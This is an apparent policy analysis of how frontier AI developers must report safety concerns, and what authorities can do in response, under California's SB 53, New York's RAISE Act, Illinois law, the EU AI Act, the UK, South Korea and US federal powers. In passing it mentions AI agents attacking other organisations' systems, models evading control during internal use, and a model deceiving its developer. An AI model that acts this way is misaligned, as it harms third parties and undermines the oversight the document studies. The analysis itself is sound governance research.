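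California's governor has since sought to widen reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his order of 18 September, in which he asked two agencies, including Cal OES, for recommendations by 16 November. He also asked how the state could require outside safety evaluators, independent checks on companies' frameworks, and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

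In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, but the announcement does not amend the law (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Of the ideas in the September order, independent checks on frameworks would probably do the most to reveal an unresolved threshold crossing, because a checker might find that a company had fallen short of its own security level, whereas a longer list of incidents would still concern things that had already gone wrong.

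### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 has a reporting duty that does not depend on an incident. A large frontier developer that assesses the catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of its models must send Cal OES a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives Cal OES in writing.

A developer may use a powerful model internally for a long time before releasing it. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they make a new model available to outsiders, but not when they only use it themselves. For a model that stays inside the company, the confidential summary may therefore be the state's only regular source of information.

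The law does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer does not have to list the thresholds its models have crossed, compare its safeguards with those its framework calls for, or say when it expects to close any gap. The summary could not lawfully be materially misleading, but Cal OES might learn very little from one that is short and accurate.

The phrase "resulting from internal use" could also exclude the most important facts. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "storage" and "use" separately, but the summaries cover only risk from internal use. If a model that staff use to automate research evades their control, the risk clearly comes from internal use. If a foreign state steals the weights from a server, the risk arguably comes from storage, since it would exist even if staff never used the model. On this reading, the hypothetical developer could assess and honestly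 report the danger of its automated research but omit that its security is a year behind.

The act could be read more broadly, so that the summary must also cover weight security. Staff who use a model every day need copies of it on working machines, which gives thieves more opportunities, and the act directs courts to construe its provisions liberally to serve its purposes. A cautious company would therefore include weight security.

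Timing is another difficulty. If the hypothetical developer sent a summary a week before its tests showed that the model could automate AI research, it could wait almost three months to send the next one. It could also have chosen a slower schedule from the start, provided the schedule was reasonable.

The summaries are therefore the most likely way for the state to learn of an unresolved threshold crossing. They give Cal OES a fair chance of learning that a developer cannot reliably control a model during internal use, but a much smaller chance of learning that a developer cannot keep a model's weights secure.

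### The duty to follow a published framework

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The state does not set the standards. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

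A developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks state law. If a developer's framework rules out further training until the developer has adequate security, and it keeps training anyway, the Attorney General can sue. This gives the more definite commitments some legal force but does little for vague ones.

Google's statement that it will "aim to share" information with governments might also become enforceable if it belongs to the framework that counts under California's SB 53. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for the law, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not count. But the law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that this covers both documents.

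A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the invented case, a developer that lowered its security standard to avoid breaking its own rules would have to defend this in public. The state might learn more from this than from a confidential summary. The developer could redact details to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allowed.

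False statements are a separate violation. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The hypothetical developer could stay quiet about much of its security gap, but it could not claim to have the protection its framework calls for.

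Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The total might be larger if a breach continues for months, because the law does not explain how to count violations in that case. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. Still, the maximum penalty is small compared with the value of a few months' lead over a rival.

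### What employees may disclose

An employee can lawfully report dangers that the company has no duty to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

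Neither condition requires anyone to have been hurt. A security engineer at the invented developer might report that the company was continuing to train its model in breach of its own framework, even if the company had sent nothing to Cal OES. A developer may not prevent such a disclosure by contract or punish an employee for making it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

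Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These protections make it riskier for a company to conceal a breach. But a state can hardly rely on whistleblowers, who must first learn of the problem and then decide that reporting it is worth the risk to their careers.

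### What Cal OES can do with a report

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires Cal OES to provide a way for developers and the public to report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security.

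Cal OES has no comparable duty to review the summaries of risk from internal use. It must set up a confidential way to submit them, and it must protect them and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The section expressly permits Cal OES to pass on certain reports, including those about past disasters, but its list does not include the summaries, which might warn of a future disaster. The codified section on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, has the same list. Cal OES might have authority to share the summaries under some other law.

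The gap also affects enforcement. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework, and the clearest evidence of a breach may be in a summary held by Cal OES. The section does not expressly let Cal OES forward that summary to the Attorney General, though a whistleblower can go to the Attorney General directly.

SB 53 does not let Cal OES order a developer to stop training, withdraw a model or improve its security. It also does not let the agency inspect a company, test a model or demand more information after receiving a report. The only court orders it provides for protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Other state laws, including those on emergencies, might give officials more power, and SB 53 does not limit duties or remedies under them.

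Judging by its findings and incident list, SB 53 seems designed mainly for transparency. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch, and CalMatters describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed. It would be unfair to criticise Cal OES for not using powers that legislators chose not to give it, but a company that sends it a notice should not expect a decision in return.

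Cal OES does not appear to have published any figures on the reports it has received. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. From 1 January 2027, the law requires an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The annual report need not include the internal-use summaries, and California exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from its public records law. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether developers have sent detailed warnings, brief formalities or nothing at all.

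### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Both states use California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident, so a missing safeguard is not reportable as an incident in any of the three states.

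The main differences concern what happens after an incident and what officials may do with the internal-use summaries.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident trigger | Harm, or a model's deception of its developer | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
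| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Quarterly, or another schedule that the office accepts | Quarterly, or another schedule that the agency accepts |
| Express power to pass summaries on | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
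| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to order a halt because a model is unsafe | No | No | No |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives officials the most freedom to act on an early warning. The new office may send summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with developers. It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, and it can refuse a developer's proposal to submit the summaries less often than every three months.

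New York's office may also make rules, including rules that add reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* highlights this power. The office could plausibly use it to require developers to report an unresolved threshold crossing, and to set the deadline and contents of the report. A company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act, but the act's wording is broad. Neither of the other two states gives its agency a comparable general power.

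Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections of its own, so the state lacks one of California's sources of information. Employees there would have to rely on other laws for protection.

Illinois relies more on outside auditors. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one part of the act, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The company must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them.

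An auditor would probably discover that the invented developer had fallen short of its security level. But if the audit ended shortly before the model crossed the threshold, the next one might not begin until the year-long gap was closing. The company would then have 30 days after receiving the report to publish it and send it to the agency and the Attorney General, with redactions that could probably cover the details of its weak security. An audit can make a company more careful throughout the year, but it is not a reliable way to inform the state quickly.

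New York and Illinois also have a rule that resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the scheme's running costs. The statement need only cover the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus anything else the agency asks for. Neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is unsafe. If a developer fails to file, officials can, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalties.

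Under all three laws, the hypothetical developer would not have to report its security gap as an incident. New York's office could do the most with an honest summary, and an Illinois auditor might eventually find the gap. No official could use these laws to make the developer stop training until it had fixed the problem.

### Whether federal action has displaced these laws

Federal law overrides (pre-empts) conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that pre-empts it. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

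President Donald Trump's administration has tried other means of limiting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these efforts to a December 2025 executive order, which directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.

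None of these is a statute. The executive order directs federal officials to bring lawsuits, and a court would have to decide whether a state law is pre-empted. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law on its own. EPIC firmly opposes pre-emption, but the administration is itself seeking legislation, which suggests that it also sees limits to what it can do without Congress.

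Federal pressure can still prevent a state from passing a law. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A Utah House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Its failure does not affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois, although it may discourage other states from copying them.

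Congress has come closer to acting, but its members disagree about how far a federal law should go. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

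The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws cover transparency and incident reporting, and the Illinois law also requires audits. The word "new" might protect obligations already in force, but developers would probably dispute this in court. The clause could also stop a state from adding a duty to report missing safeguards.

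Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Those requirements could matter a great deal to the invented developer, whose model helps build its successor. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

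Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the next Congress is less likely to pass a law overriding stronger state rules. If it set a federal minimum instead, someone would have to decide which state rules are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but Illinois's audit requirement is harder to compare with New York's power to make rules.

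## Which authorities outside the United States can receive a notice and act on it?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, can require a developer to withdraw an unsafe model from the market, which officials in California, New York and Illinois cannot do. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and impose large fines.

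These powers come from the EU AI Act. The act covers general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models.

### What a developer must report

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the act's criterion for high-impact capabilities, or after learning that it will, according to *Article 52* in the Commission's current text of the act. The criterion is closely tied to the amount of computing used in training. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

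This notice could arrive before training ends, earlier than anything a developer must send to Cal OES. But in the notice, the developer only has to show that the model meets the criterion, and need not say whether it can protect the model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Weak protection of the weights can therefore be a breach in itself, whereas under SB 53 it is a breach only if the developer promised better protection in its own framework.

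The act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what signatories should do about safety and security. Companies can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means.

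The table gives the main deadlines. The first comes from the act and the rest from the Code.

| What the developer sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | 2 weeks after the model meets the criterion, or after the developer learns that it will |
| Safety framework, and any update | 5 business days after internal approval |
| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report and the AI Office's trust |
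| Updated model report | 5 business days after internal approval |
| Report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Report of a death | 10 days |
| Report of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or of a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The incident deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. If a foreign state copied a signatory's weights, the signatory would have to tell the AI Office within five days of finding out, whereas California would require a report only after an injury or death.

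The model report is much more detailed than the summaries California requires. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also state which attackers its security is meant to stop, what protections it has, and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. Those redactions could matter for an American company whose tests involve classified information about weapons.

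A signatory's framework could also give early warning, because it must include the company's estimates of when a model will exceed the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The invented developer might therefore have told the AI Office months in advance that it expected to automate AI research. If it later lowered its security standard, it would have to send the office the new version of its framework and explain the change.

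### When a signatory finds the risk unacceptable

Under the Code, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must define risk levels mainly by what a model can do, include at least one level that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail.

A signatory will then proceed with the "development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must reduce them before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. This is close to the promise to stop that companies originally made in their frameworks, except that the commitment now helps a company show that it is obeying the law.

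The rule has no exception for cases where a rival is close behind. The Code's security commitment makes one allowance, for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is a narrow and fairly sensible form of the marginal-risk argument, but it would not help the invented developer, whose model has no public equivalent.

However, the Code does not require a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable to notify the AI Office. The model report is due when a model goes on the market, and in it the developer must explain why the risk is acceptable. A developer that cannot explain this should not release the model, so it may have no report to send. The AI Office would therefore mostly receive reports about models whose developers believe the risk is acceptable.

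The AI Office is more likely to hear about models already on the market. If a signatory has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, it must update the model report within a reasonable time and send the Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models on the market, it must usually send an update at least every six months anyway.

A signatory must also assess at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and sooner if it has grounds to think it will fall short. The assessment covers any failures, the reasons for them and plans to fix them. This is nearly the notice the invented developer ought to send, but the Code does not require the signatory to submit it, so the AI Office would have to ask for it.

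### What the Commission can do with a report

The European Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these are not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Hill reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the rules become enforceable for existing models in August 2027, a year later than for new ones.

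If it needs more, the Commission can formally request documents and information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this power the foundation of the system, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot tell whether a company is complying. A company that ignores the request or sends a misleading answer risks a fine.

The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text, it can do this to judge compliance when it doesn't have enough information, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

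Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access that the European Commission can demand from a developer may include the model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. An evaluator with this access could directly check a claim about weight security, which nobody could do from a confidential summary in California.

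After that, the Commission can require changes. *Article 93* in the European Commission's text allows it to request that a company adopt safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined. The Commission can instead accept a company's offer of safeguards and make it binding.

On paper, the Commission may find it easier to take a model off the market than to make its developer protect it. The clause on general compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity. To require better security for a model's weights, the Commission would probably have to use the clause on safeguards, which applies only when an evaluation has already raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and withdrawal has no such condition.

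Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, far above California's $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

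In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be both an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and an apparent breach of the act, so a dangerous model that breaks no rule would not qualify. A company might also challenge this power in court, because it appears in the procedural regulation and not in the act's own articles on evaluations, measures or fines.

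### Who signed, and the first requests

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the Code, according to Christoph. Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, still has to obey the AI Act, and the Commission has indicated that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026, after models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in hacking incidents. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only selected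 developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security.

The Commission did not identify the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

The security questions are relevant to an unresolved threshold crossing. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or other AI systems, from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A company a year away from adequate security would struggle to answer the theft question honestly without revealing that, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine. An information request that covers the right model can therefore reveal a fact that the Code does not require a company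 to volunteer.

By 9 September the Commission had disclosed no findings from the requests. Nemko Digital still described evaluations and other measures as possible next steps and reported no order to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Would these powers reach a model used only inside a US company?

The hypothetical developer is American and uses its model to automate its own research. Its location does not matter much, because Article 2 of the act, in the copy held by ETO AGORA, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. But this developer has not placed its model on any market.

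The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes this to mean that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The exclusion was presumably written for models that researchers are still working on, but its wording could also cover a model that does the researchers' work.

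There are three ways in which the Commission might still argue that the act applies.

- **The model serves a European product.** The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into a system of its own that it sells or puts into service. Purely internal use is normally exempt, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also extends the obligations to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. The Commission could argue that a model which designs the company's next commercial model is essential in this sense. But the company could reply that it has put nothing into service in the EU, and that a research tool is not part of the product.

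- **The model is a version of one already on sale.** In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the non-profit quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Anything the developer later builds from that run counts as the same model. If the research model came from the same run as a model that Europeans can already buy, the duties on risk and cybersecurity would probably cover both. If the developer had started a fresh run for internal use only, this argument would fail.

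- **The developer intends to sell the model later.** The guidelines also require companies to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life, including before release. A company with plans for a European launch would have difficulty claiming that these duties begin only on launch day. One with no such plans would have a better case.

The developer may also have signed the Code, whose signatories promise not to proceed with developing or using a model that poses unacceptable risks. This promise fits the invented case well, but the Code is a means of showing compliance with the act. If the act does not apply to the model, then the Commission probably cannot fine the company for breaking the promise.

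The AI Office might learn about the research model indirectly. When a signatory reports on a model that is on sale, it must describe how it intends to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If the research model were doing this work, the developer would have to mention it at least in general terms, but would not have to describe the research model's security.

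Even if the act applied, the Commission's strongest measures would not work well here. Ordering a model's withdrawal from the European market has no effect if the model was never on that market, and banning its release would not stop the company from using it in California. The Commission might require better security as a safeguard, backed by a fine based on worldwide turnover. That would be a serious threat to a company with European customers, but the process would be slow and the company would probably fight it in court.

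Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members of the European Parliament raised the case of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, pointed to the powers due in August but acknowledged that the act excludes military uses. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a new EU plan on AI and cybersecurity consisted mostly of recommendations, and that the Commission was relying on negotiated access to American models. Negotiation may still be the quickest way to see a model that has not been released in Europe.

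### The United Kingdom

The UK government can receive a notice from an AI developer and study the model, but it has no law written to make the developer act. UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory power to demand access to a model or block a release, so it tests models by agreement with the companies.

The UK government has promised to change this. Its *Government response on cyber security for AI* repeated a pledge from the 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, to place "binding requirements" on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. The law would build on the voluntary commitments made in Seoul and strengthen the institute's role. But the government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, and that month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI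 bill and a single regulator.

A notice to the UK could still be useful. UK AISI could test the model, suggest safeguards and warn ministers, and a company may speak more freely to a body that cannot punish it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the UK government could plausibly be one of the "appropriate" authorities in Google's notice clause. The invented developer could also ask for help against foreign spies. But UK AISI could not stop the developer if it declined the advice and carried on.

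### South Korea

South Korea is one of the few Asian countries with a general law that covers the safety of the most advanced AI systems, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Companies whose systems were trained with more than a set amount of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

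South Korea's rules come closer than the EU's Code to requiring a report on missing safeguards, because a company has to account for its efforts to reduce risk as well as for incidents. The responsible ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. But the maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

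The act covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in the country. The invented developer could argue that a model running only on its own American servers affects neither. If the ministry disagreed and ordered it to stop, the fine would be less than the company spends on a few hours of training.

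## Could a US authority stop or restrict a model after a notice?

No federal statute gives a US agency a general power to halt a dangerous AI model. But in June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline within hours. The department relied on export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, and lawyers disagree about whether that law authorizes such an order. The government's other powers are slower, narrower or meant for different problems. None clearly allows an official to stop a company from using a model on its own computers.

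### Who would receive a notice

The federal government once had a reporting requirement that suited an unresolved threshold crossing fairly well. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect model weights. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that his authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on supplying the nation's defence. The invented developer would have had to describe its security to the government, but could have left out that its own framework called for stronger security. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024 but never finalised the rule. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and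 no general federal reporting duty has replaced it.

CAISI is now the obvious recipient of a notice, but it cannot demand information or give orders, and companies deal with it by agreement. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave CAISI's parent agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public information about the tests.

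But CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, can give orders. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July 2026 a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whether BIS had analysed the Anthropic models itself. He replied that this work belonged to another part of the department, CAISI. The officials who control exports may therefore hear what a developer tells CAISI in confidence.

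On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications, uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not allow this part to be used to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

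CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the details by early August but kept them confidential, and that companies need not say whether they took part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The scheme would also suit the invented developer poorly, because it has no release planned and its main problem is not its model's cyber ability.

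A presidential memorandum of 5 June may be more help to a company that lacks protection against foreign spies. In it, Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with AI companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include joint testing and technical support, although the company has no right to that help.

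The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not add a federal recipient for such notices. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge. The government does not appoint the auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and companies need not publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. An auditor who found the invented developer's security gap would report it to the developer's board.

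On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That might matter in a lawsuit after an accident.

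On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It coordinates federal policy and has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its members will also review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. They may recommend a proper federal channel for these reports. The force's announced tasks do not include giving orders to companies.

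In September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, Axios reported that the United States had also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel is between governments, so a developer could not use it. Officials might use it to pass on news of an accident, but they would have little reason to tell China that an American company's weights were poorly protected. Cybernews reports that on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

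### The legal powers

Officials who wanted to act on a notice would have to find authority in an existing law. The table lists the main candidates. The speeds are estimates, except for export controls, where the June order provides an example.

| Power | Legal trigger | What an official could order | Speed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | A licence before foreigners, including staff, get the model | Hours | Using a model remotely may not be an export |
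| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Priority for government orders, allocation of resources, reports | Days to weeks | Congress wrote it to secure supply, not to stop development |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | A ban on dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Days | Exemption for informational materials; weak reach over a domestic model |
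| Procurement exclusion | A supply-chain risk | Exclusion from government contracts | Days to weeks | The company can still run the model |
| Federal Trade Commission | An unfair or deceptive practice | An end to the practice, sometimes deletion of a model | Weeks to years | An internal model has no consumers |
| Court injunction | A valid legal claim and likely irreparable harm | Whatever the claim supports, including a halt | Hours to weeks | Few claims exist before harm occurs |
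| State emergency powers | A disaster or extreme peril | Emergency rules, use of private property | Hours | A security gap may not be an emergency |

### Export controls

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). BIS does not have to consult the public first. Kessler told Congress that BIS does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, although they review ordinary licence applications.

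The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, and by the end of the month he had withdrawn the letter, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

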